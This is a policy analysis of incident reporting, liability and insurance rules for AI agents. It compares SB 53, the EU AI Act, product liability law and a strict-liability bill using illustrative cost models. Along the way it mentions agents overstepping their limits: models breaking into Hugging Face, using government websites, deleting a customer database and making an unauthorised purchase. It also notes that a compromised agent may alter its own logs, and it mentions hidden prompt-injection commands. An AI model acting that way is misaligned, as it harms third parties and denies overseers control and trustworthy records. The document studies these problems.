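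Other developers may learn little even from a reportable incident. SB 53 exempts the reports from California's public records law, and the state will publish only an annual summary without names. Companies therefore have less reason to fear reporting, but the summary will probably lack the technical detail other developers need.

The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. Under the earlier reporting condition, a company that sees a 50% chance of an unreported incident being discovered would report it only if reporting cost no more than $1 million. If the chance of discovery were 10%, the limit would be about $111,000. These are small sums for a developer that fears lawsuits or losing a large customer.

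OpenAI reported the Hugging Face intrusion to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises the largest models. The office found the report insufficient and opened an investigation. It is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the intrusion, because the EU AI Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights or serious harm to property. Cybersecurity breaches can count under the European Commission's guidance, but it is not binding.

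Article 73 has a similar gap. *Beyond Predictable Paths* notes that harm triggers the duty to report, so a company need not report that someone has taken control of its agent unless a listed harm has followed. Lawmakers also postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems, including the six-month rule on logs, to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. A provider could therefore have to report a failure more than a year before the law requires it to keep the logs that would explain it.

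Article 73 could eventually help the job applicant wrongly rejected by a screening system, because illegal discrimination may count as a breach of fundamental rights. It would probably not have covered the PocketOS incident, because an ordinary coding agent is not a high-risk system under the Act.

The state laws and Article 55 also do not cover agents that other people build on freely available models. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) point out that developers had released hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents by early 2026, many of which could browse the web or control a computer. If an agent built on a downloaded model goes wrong, the model's developer may have no logs and never hear about it. Matias and Zhang want independent reporting channels that do not depend on the largest developers.

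### A wider definition, without a duty

In mid-October, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, National Security Agency, and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published voluntary guidance that comes closer to covering the 2026 cases. Hoefer explains that the guidance defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. An incident can qualify even if it harms no one outside the company. The guidance also covers near misses and gives companies a way to report to the three agencies.

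The visa applications appear to fit this definition, although the department processed none of them. The definition does not cover an agent that follows a hidden command on a malicious web page, because the guidance treats the attacker as the main cause. A company may therefore have to investigate an incident before it can classify it, and the investigation may require the full record of what the agent read.

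GovAI recommends that mandatory reporting cover near misses and failures during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of serious cases, rules on what data developers must preserve, and better ways to identify whose agent was responsible. Such identification would have helped Hugging Face in July, when it knew that an agent had attacked it but not whom to contact. GovAI also suggests testing safe harbours for companies that report early and candidly, then checking that they fix the fault and that the lessons reach other developers.

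### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive is due to apply to products that companies place on the market after December 9, 2026. It replaces rules from 1985 and makes clear that software, including AI systems that customers use over the internet, is a product. A manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective product even if it took reasonable care. A company that supplies a defective component, such as an AI model inside another company's agent, can be liable too.

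Claimants still have to prove a defect, the harm and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. If a claimant shows that the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds. If the company does not comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. Companies can try to rebut these presumptions.

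Suppose a household agent switches off a freezer full of medicine and its owner falls ill. The owner could ask for the agent's logs, and a developer that hid them would risk losing the case. A developer that had never kept logs would have none to disclose, but the court might still presume a defect because the missing records made proof so difficult. The rule on complexity therefore reduces the advantage of keeping no records.

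The directive could also help people learn from failures, because EU countries must publish final appeal judgments in these cases. A company can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time, although countries may remove this defence for some products. Once one developer has publicly described a type of failure, others will find it harder to argue that they could not have known.

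However, the directive compensates only individuals, and only for death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of data that they do not use for work. The rental companies that lost bookings when PocketOS's database disappeared could not claim under it, and neither could a job applicant who had suffered only discrimination or lost wages. In 2025, the Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier to prove negligence involving AI, so these victims depend on national laws.

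### Unsettled law in the United States

US courts have few precedents for deciding whether the developer or the user of an agent should pay for the damage it does. Eastland (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that both developers and users shape an agent's behaviour.

Criminal law is poorly suited to these cases because the main federal hacking law requires proof that someone intentionally entered a computer without permission, and no one at OpenAI or Anthropic appears to have meant their models to do so. Tucker cites legal experts who think prosecutors would face an extremely high burden.

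Negligence requires no such intention. One lawyer whom Tucker quotes compares a developer to the owner of a tiger, who may be responsible for an unlocked cage without wanting the tiger to hurt anyone. The case would depend on what the company knew and which precautions it took. OpenAI's August report helps a claimant with both, since it reveals that staff had seen unauthorised internet access in May and that the company later resumed its hacking tests. Rule 407 prevents a claimant from using OpenAI's later security improvements to prove negligence, but it would not normally exclude the company's account of what happened before those improvements.

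### A proposal for strict liability

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce risks from powerful technologies, published a model bill for legislatures to adopt. As Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) explains, developers of the most advanced models would be strictly liable if their models caused any of the following, in one event or over 12 months:

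- the deaths of at least 100 people
- serious injury to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- at least $1 billion in property damage

Deployers, end users and universities would be exempt from this liability. Developers could not use contracts to make others pay or to force victims into private arbitration, and they could not argue that a model had acted on its own. A company that released a model for others to download would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years, even if someone else had modified it.

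The institute compares advanced AI to explosives and toxic chemicals, which can cause disasters even when handled carefully. It argues that victims cannot prove negligence when the developer holds the evidence, and that small companies cannot test or fix the models that developers make them responsible for. Strict liability would give developers a stronger reason to make models safe before release.

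The bill could also help investigators. Deployers hold many of the logs needed to explain an agent's actions. If deployers were exempt from the largest claims, they would have less reason to withhold those logs, although they could still face ordinary negligence claims. The ban on forced arbitration would bring more evidence into open court, at least in cases that did not settle.

One objection is that the bill deters companies least where the harm is greatest, because a developer cannot pay more than the total of its assets and insurance. Another is that five years of liability might persuade developers to stop releasing downloadable models, because they cannot monitor or repair copies on other people's computers. Fewer unmonitored agents would then be in use, but victims such as Hugging Face would also have fewer models to help them investigate an attack.

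The threshold also creates a problem for reporting. Suppose a developer knows that one fault has caused 10,000 customers of other companies to lose property worth $90,000 each, or $900 million in total. If it searches its logs and finds another 1,200 victims, the total rises to $1.008 billion. The developer would then be strictly liable for losses it might not have been liable for under negligence, so it has a strong reason not to search. A duty to look for victims or report incidents would counteract this, but the institute's summary of the bill includes neither.

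None of the 2026 intrusions came close to the threshold. The bill would have left their victims with the same claims as before, and it would affect everyday failures such as the PocketOS deletion only indirectly, if at all.

### From a warning to an offer of leniency

The US government changed its approach to reporting twice within about six weeks. At the end of September, President Trump set up an advanced AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force and signed a nonbinding accord with leading AI companies. Days later, the Federal Trade Commission threatened legal action over unsafe products.

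On October 9, after Anthropic disclosed its models' use of government websites, the task force warned that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm, and said it would not tolerate delays. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) first reported the statement. The task force called disclosure a national security obligation but named no penalty, and Fischer and Presta find no federal law that clearly requires companies to report such breakouts. A company that knew this could reasonably doubt that staying silent would have any consequences.

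On November 12, officials from the same task force told federal agencies that the agencies' existing standards for acting against companies after cyber incidents might discourage disclosure. *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026) attributes this to an unnamed official because the meeting was private. The task force advised agencies to limit regulatory liability for the next 12 months and possibly longer.

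The two policies could work together, because the October warning was aimed at delay and the November advice at punishment for the incident itself. In the earlier example, damages are 10, the cost of exposure is 2 and the tracing probability is 0.3. If the company also faces a regulatory fine of 5 for the incident, reporting costs it 17 and silence costs it 5.1 on average, so the government needs a penalty of about 40 for hiding the incident to make reporting worthwhile. If the government waives the fine, the necessary penalty falls back to 28, but without any penalty for silence the company still does better by not reporting.

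The advice leaves most of a company's legal risk in place. Victims can still sue for damages and may be able to use the company's report as evidence. State attorneys general can still enforce state laws such as SB 53, and the EU can continue its investigation of OpenAI. Federal agencies do not have to follow the advice, and Congress has not changed the laws they enforce. Because the advice has a time limit, a company that reports in the eleventh month cannot be sure that an agency will still be lenient in the thirteenth. As Eastland describes it, the advice also lacks the deadlines that EPA's audit policy sets for reporting and repair.

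It is too early to measure the effect on disclosure. The main disclosures of 2026 came before the November advice, so fear of federal regulators had not prevented them, although it may have delayed some or prevented others that remain unknown. A rise in reports over the coming months could have other causes. Developers have monitored their tests more closely since the intrusions, and Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reports that on December 3 the task force and the companies agreed to an end-of-month deadline for hiring outside safety auditors. Those auditors may find more failures, which could increase reports even if the offer of leniency has no effect.

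## Combinations of rules compared for AI agents

The November advice to federal agencies would remove only one cost of reporting, the regulatory fine. Liability, insurance and reporting duties change the other costs, and applying each to the same case makes the three easier to compare.

Suppose an agent like the one at PocketOS quietly deletes a few customers' records instead of a whole database. A car rental company that loses bookings may blame its own staff, while the agent's developer can see in its logs what happened. To illustrate with invented numbers, the developer would owe damages of 10 and lose another 2 from exposure, and there is a 0.3 chance that someone else traces the harm to it. By the reporting condition above, the developer reports if it would lose no more by reporting than by staying silent.

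### Five combinations

Under strict liability with voluntary reports, reporting costs the developer 12 and staying silent costs 3.6 on average, as before. The developer therefore stays silent, so seven in ten victims bear their own losses.

If the law also makes reports compulsory, the penalty for silence has to reach 28, as calculated earlier.

Now suppose that everyone who deploys an agent must buy insurance that pays anyone the agent harms. The rental company shows that it lost records from a system an agent was working on, and the insurer pays it 10. To get that money back, the insurer looks for similar claims and demands the developer's logs. If this raises the tracing probability to 0.8, a penalty of 3 is enough, because 0.8 × (12 + 3) = 12. If the insurer were worse at tracing and raised the probability only to 0.5, the penalty would have to be 12.

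Under evidence protection, the developer must report to a body that keeps the report confidential, and no court may use it, so reporting doesn't make victims more likely to trace the harm. The developer expects to pay 0.3 × 12 = 3.6 if it reports, and the same plus 0.3 times the penalty if it stays silent. Any penalty above zero is therefore enough to make reporting the less expensive choice, but 70% of the harm still goes untraced.

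If a developer that reports gets full immunity from damages, it bears only the exposure cost of 2, while staying silent would cost it 3.6. So it reports even without the threat of a penalty, but the victims get nothing and the developer has little reason to prevent the next deletion.

| Combination | Cost of reporting | Cost of silence before any penalty | Penalty needed | Saved by not looking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
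| Strict liability, voluntary reports | 12 | 3.6 | No penalty exists | 0 |
| Strict liability, compulsory reports | 12 | 3.6 | 28 | 8.4 |
| Insurer-first payment, compulsory reports | 12 | 9.6 | 3 | 2.4 |
| Evidence protection, compulsory reports | 3.6 | 3.6 | Anything above 0 | 0 |
| Full immunity for those who report | 2 | 3.6 | None | −1.6 |

The last column compares a developer that never searches its logs with one that finds the harm and reports it where reporting is compulsory. The comparison excludes the cost of searching and the value of fixing the fault. Searching is cheaper for the developer under full immunity, but a large penalty again makes it cheaper not to search.

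In *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Haykel (2025) sorts the options for agents in a similar way. The "stick" is ordinary liability, the "carrot" is immunity in return for audits or disclosure, and the "net" is compensation without proof of fault. Haykel warns that a no-fault fund could make developers less careful. If joining were voluntary, the safest developers might also stay out to avoid subsidising the rest.

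Recourse reduces the first problem. Haykel's model is the US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, which pays victims when the polluter cannot or will not, then tries to recover the money from the polluter.

Haykel also describes limited forms of immunity, such as a cap on damages. If the cap were 4, the penalty needed under compulsory reporting would fall from 28 to 14, but each rental company would lose 6. Another form is immunity only against customers who signed a contract with the developer. That would not change the developer's decision here, because the rental company never signed one.

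A 2025 California bill, SB 813, would have let private bodies certify developers, who could then use the certificate as a defence in court. Haykel fears that these bodies would compete for clients by being lenient.

### Joining insurance to protected reports

Insurer-first payment and evidence protection each fix a weakness in the other. If the two are combined, the insurer pays the rental company at once, and the developer sends a protected report explaining what went wrong. The protection does not cover the raw logs, as in Schwarcz and colleagues' proposal for cyberattacks, so the insurer can then use them to try to recover what it paid.

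With a tracing probability of 0.8, reporting a fault costs the developer 0.8 × 12 = 9.6, and staying silent costs 9.6 plus 0.8 times the penalty. Any penalty above zero again makes reporting cheaper than silence. The developer saves nothing by not looking for faults, and it has a reason to look because it might be able to fix a fault before more claims arise.

On average, the insurer recovers 8 of the 10 it paid. It passes on the other 2 through premiums, so the companies that use agents pay it instead of the victims.

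The table below compares the combinations. The figure for care is what a harm of 10 costs the developer, which is also the most the developer would spend to prevent it. This figure also affects deployment, because a developer will release an agent only if the agent earns more than that amount for each harm it causes.

| Combination | Deployment | Reports of known harm | Reports of near misses | Average compensation for a loss of 10 | Care |
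|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, voluntary reports | Too much | Few | Few | 3 | 3.6 |
| Strict liability, compulsory reports | Cautious | Yes, if the developer can pay the penalty | Few, unless the duty covers them | 10 | 12 |
| Insurer-first payment | Cautious, and limited by the supply of insurance | Yes | Few | 10, at once | 12 |
| Evidence protection | Too much | Yes | Many | 3 | 3.6 |
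| Full immunity | The most | Yes | Few | 0 | 2 |
| Insurance with protected reports | About right, if insurance is available | Yes | Many | 10, at once | 9.6 |

"Too much" here leaves out the value of lessons to others, which could justify some of the extra deployment.

Immunity from liability does little to encourage developers to report near misses, because they owe no damages for them. Developers keep quiet about near misses to avoid embarrassment and lost customers, so they need confidentiality to report them. Near misses may also make up most of what there is to learn. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) cites a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm.

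The joint scheme leaves out people who do not know they have a claim, such as a job applicant wrongly rejected by a screening system. To cover them, the law would have to require the company to notify the people affected as well as the reporting body.

### Missing logs

An insurer can trace a harm only if someone has kept the records. If the tracing probability falls back to 0.3 for a developer without logs, each harm costs the developer 3.6 instead of 9.6, so it saves 6 per harm by not keeping logs.

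A legal duty to keep logs would remove this advantage if somebody enforced it. An insurer seeking recourse would quickly discover that the logs were missing, and a court could then presume that the developer was responsible, much as EU courts may presume a defect when a company withholds evidence. The EU's AI Act requires some logs to be kept for six months, which may be too short if a rental company notices missing records only at its annual audit.

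In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, Dixon and Frase (2024) suggest an AI version of an aircraft's flight recorder. During an incident, it would automatically save information about the system's surroundings and a snapshot of the model's technical data. They expect companies to worry about trade secrets and security.

Saved logs are useful only if nobody has altered them. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes recording cryptographic fingerprints of selected logs on a blockchain, so that later tampering would be detectable. This could help establish when a company detected an incident and what evidence it had at each stage, which was hard to determine after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

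A fingerprint cannot show whether the system logged everything. *Beyond Predictable Paths* warns that a compromised agent may manipulate its own logs, and that an attacker who knows the reporting rules could design an attack that would not show up in a report. It treats the completeness of reports as an unsolved research problem.

### Leaked reports

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a protected report will leak and lead the victims to the developer. With evidence protection alone, the developer would report only if it faced a penalty of at least 2.8 for not reporting. In the joint scheme, a penalty of 0.3 would be enough, because the insurer would probably have traced the harm anyway, so the leak would add little to the developer's costs.

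Attackers might also target a system only to force its owner to file a mandatory report containing confidential information. *Beyond Predictable Paths* suggests publishing reports only in aggregate, but other developers would learn less from them.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of California's governor, offers a better compromise, in which the government would keep reports confidential but could share anonymised findings with other developers who might benefit.

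Some evidence suggests that people value legal protection. In a survey cited by Wei and Heim, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if lawyers could not obtain the reports. The physicians were predicting their own behavior, and they may act differently in practice.

Protection may also not be enough to get companies to take part. The US railway regulator set up a confidential reporting system modelled on the one for pilots and also had NASA run it, but only 23 of 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would be easier to persuade, since these companies compete intensely and have been reluctant to share technical information. Most AI workers also lack the unions that help run some of aviation's programmes.

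### Disputes between developer and deployer

Recourse may depend on whose loss the insurer paid. The rental company did nothing wrong, so its insurer has a relatively simple claim. But if the insurer paid for the deployer's own loss, the developer can argue that the deployer was partly to blame, for instance because it gave the agent too much access.

US states treat shared fault very differently. The table applies the rules Haykel describes to a loss of 10. It leaves out South Dakota, which has its own rule.

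| Rule | Where | Recovery if the deployer was 10% at fault | 50% at fault | 60% at fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any fault bars the claim | Four states and Washington, DC | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fault of 50% or more bars it | 10 states | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Fault of 51% or more bars it | 23 states | 9 | 5 | 0 |
| Fault only reduces it | 12 states | 9 | 5 | 4 |

The contractual caps that CSIS describes could reduce these sums further. If the insurer then stopped investigating, the tracing probability could fall back towards 0.3.

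Users can easily contribute to an agent's mistake. In February 2025, OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of the journalist Geoffrey Fowler's money on eggs. Fowler had logged the agent into a grocery account that held payment details but had not authorised a purchase. Haykel expects developers to argue in many such cases that the user was at least half to blame.

Haykel proposes shifting the burden of proof. If a claimant showed that the harm resulted from an agent departing from published reliability methods or industry best practice, the court would presume the developer liable unless the developer proved otherwise. Haykel's reason is that developers can often prevent harm more cheaply than anyone else.

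That was not clearly true at PocketOS, where the deployer could have restricted the access token and the host could have delayed the deletion. The developer should therefore have a real chance to rebut the presumption.

A reporting system can require the developer and the deployer to report separately, with both accounts filed under one incident number, and leave their dispute unsettled. Each has a reason to describe the other's mistakes, so the two accounts together may reveal more than a single agreed report.

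### Insurers that settle quietly

The joint scheme needs only a small penalty for not reporting, but a regulator can't impose it without learning that the developer failed to report. If insurers trace 80% of the harms and settle all of those in secret, the developer pays the same whether or not it reports, and the penalty has no effect.

A law could instead require insurers to notify the reporting body of each recourse claim, while letting them keep the sum confidential. The body could then compare the insurers' notices with the developers' reports and investigate any harm a developer left out.

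The two lists would also help estimate how many incidents neither group had reported. In an invented example, insurers notify the body of 200 deletions and developers report 150, with 100 appearing on both lists. Developers have reported half of the incidents that insurers know about. If they report half of all incidents, the total is about 300. The lists contain 250 different incidents, so about 50 are missing from both. The number missing is probably higher, because easily noticed incidents are more likely to appear on both lists.

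In aviation, different sources of reports can complement each other. In the longer version of their paper, Wei and Heim (2025) cite an estimate that the FAA's reporting systems capture 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the database and added information to another 7% from other sources.

### Harm that no company could pay for

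Suppose the fault deletes records at thousands of businesses, causing losses of 1,000, and the developer has assets of 50. If the insurers trace the harm, the developer goes bankrupt whether or not it reported. Its expected loss is 0.8 × 50 = 40 either way, so a fine on the company, however large, gives it no further reason to report.

Insurance does not solve this, because policies have limits. A fund like the one for oil spills could pay more victims, but it could not recover the money from a bankrupt developer. Haykel sets catastrophic harm aside because scholars disagree about whether liability can deal with it.

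Governments would need other tools for disasters that a developer could not pay for, such as limits on what developers may release and personal penalties for managers who hide a known danger. Protected reports of near misses would still help, because they arrive before the developer owes anyone damages. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) focuses on threats to national security, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and proposes using incident reports to improve AI companies' security and safety procedures. Reports can serve that purpose even if the company could not pay for a disaster.

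Sometimes there is no company to pursue. Matias and Zhang describe a June 2026 demonstration in which University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available AI models running on local computers could power a worm that changed its strategy as it spread between devices. If a criminal released such a worm, an insurer could pay the victims but might never find anyone to repay it.

### Seven design choices

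Protection and penalties both depend on a working reporting system. Wei and Heim studied nine US industries, including nuclear power, pesticides and railways, and identified seven choices involved in designing such a system. The last column shows these choices for the joint scheme.

| Choice | Main options | What would suit the joint scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning or accountability | Learning through reports, accountability through recourse |
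| Who sends and receives reports | Companies, employees, users, victims and others; regulators or other bodies | Developers, deployers and insurers must report, and anyone may; a body that cannot punish receives the reports |
| Type of incident | Safety, security or violations of rights | All three, with separate handling |
| How far the danger has developed | Hazard, exposure to it, near miss or harm | Compulsory reports of serious harm, voluntary reports of the rest |
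| Enforcement | Voluntary or compulsory | Both |
| Identity of the reporter | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential, so that investigators can ask questions |
| What happens next | Sharing, publication, audit or regulatory action | Anonymised lessons for other companies, and investigation of serious cases |

Few systems pursue both learning and accountability, because the two goals require different designs. A company will not volunteer a report to an agency that may fine it. Wei and Heim suggest that governments may need a separate system for each goal. The joint scheme partly separates them, but someone still has to penalise companies that fail to report. The body that receives reports could tell a regulator whether a company had filed one without revealing what it contained.

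### Who reports, and what

Dixon and Frase, writing for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, propose three channels for reporting incidents. Companies would have to report certain incidents, organisations and individuals could report others voluntarily, and the public could describe harms they had suffered or seen. Bommasani and colleagues prefer a simpler mix of compulsory reports from developers and voluntary reports from users.

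A reporting duty that covered only developers could miss many failures of agents. In a European Commission poll cited by Wei and Heim, 81% of consumers who reported a problem with a product told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer, and 10% told a government agency. A rental company with missing records would complain to the business that ran its software, so deployers should also have to report failures, at least those that cause serious harm.

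A single contact point would make reporting easier. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center takes reports of pollution, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea, then passes each to the right agency. American companies reporting cyberattacks, by contrast, face at least 45 requirements from 22 federal agencies. Using CSET's published template for AI incident reports would make reports from different industries easier to compare.

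The reporting threshold has to be low enough to capture informative failures but high enough to keep trivial reports from obscuring them. Bommasani and colleagues would start with a short list of defined harms and widen it as evidence came in. This would make early reports more consistent, but it could exclude new kinds of failure, as happened when the Hugging Face intrusion fell below California's threshold. A voluntary channel with evidence protection could receive reports of such failures while lawmakers decided whether to change the list.

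Companies also exploit gaps in definitions. Some US states exempted encrypted data from their rules on reporting data breaches, and companies did not report breaches in which thieves had also stolen the encryption key. Consumer complaints about breaches fell 13.1% in states that closed this gap, according to a study that Wei and Heim cite. A law on agents could create a similar gap if it exempted deletions of backed-up data even when nobody could restore the backup.

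Bommasani and colleagues raise the possibility of exempting developers from some compulsory reporting if they test thoroughly before release and publish a summary. This would reward testing but lose reports of failures that only real use reveals. A lighter first report would reduce the burden while losing less information. Wei and Heim suggest requiring the company to submit a short notice soon after a severe incident is discovered and letting it add the cause later.

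### Exposure data for agents

Without data on how much agents are used, even complete incident reports would not show whether agents were becoming safer. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) borrows methods from disease surveillance, which has to work with late and incomplete reports.

For self-driving cars, they could divide incidents by the miles that companies reported to California. But their database of news reports contained only 75 incidents from July 2014 to February 2025, and the average report arrived 170 days late. For deepfakes, they had to estimate use from the popularity of eight software projects on the website GitHub, halving the value of each project's stars after two years. Stars indicate interest in a tool but don't measure how many fake videos people made with it.

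Abraham and colleagues conclude that statistics alone cannot establish the exact risk. They want expert panels to use the data to judge which of six phases a type of incident has reached, such as rapid expansion or persistent but controlled harm.

Agents are easier to track than deepfakes because the companies that run them can count tasks and actions. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that companies hosting AI models publish regular figures on queries, users or downloads, including for models whose developers cannot track them after release. Insurers that charge by use would have similar figures. For the deleted records, the most useful number would be how many times agents had permission to change a customer database, since an agent that only answers questions cannot delete anything.

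### Who receives and investigates the reports

Companies may be more open with a body that cannot punish them, as pilots are with NASA. Wei and Heim add that regulators sometimes have a reason not to ask for reports, because a long list of failures may make them look bad.

The US government has begun to design its own reporting process. According to Hoefer, its AI task force gave the job to Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, in October 2026. A channel run from his office might work for reporting attacks on government systems, but a small company that had a few records deleted might not think to use it.

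Reported incidents also need to be investigated. GovAI points out that the EU's rules do not require an independent outside investigation, and that the voluntary investigations after the Hugging Face intrusion left important questions unanswered. Dixon and Frase would create an independent agency to investigate significant AI incidents and recommend changes, as the NTSB does for transport. They would also require companies to build systems so that investigators can collect data.

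Such an agency could not examine every deletion. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that handling compulsory reports of cyberattacks would cost the US cybersecurity agency billions of dollars over ten years. An AI agency could leave ordinary claims to insurers and concentrate on cases that insurers have little reason to pursue, such as near misses, faults in models that many companies use, and harms whose victims do not know that an agent was involved.
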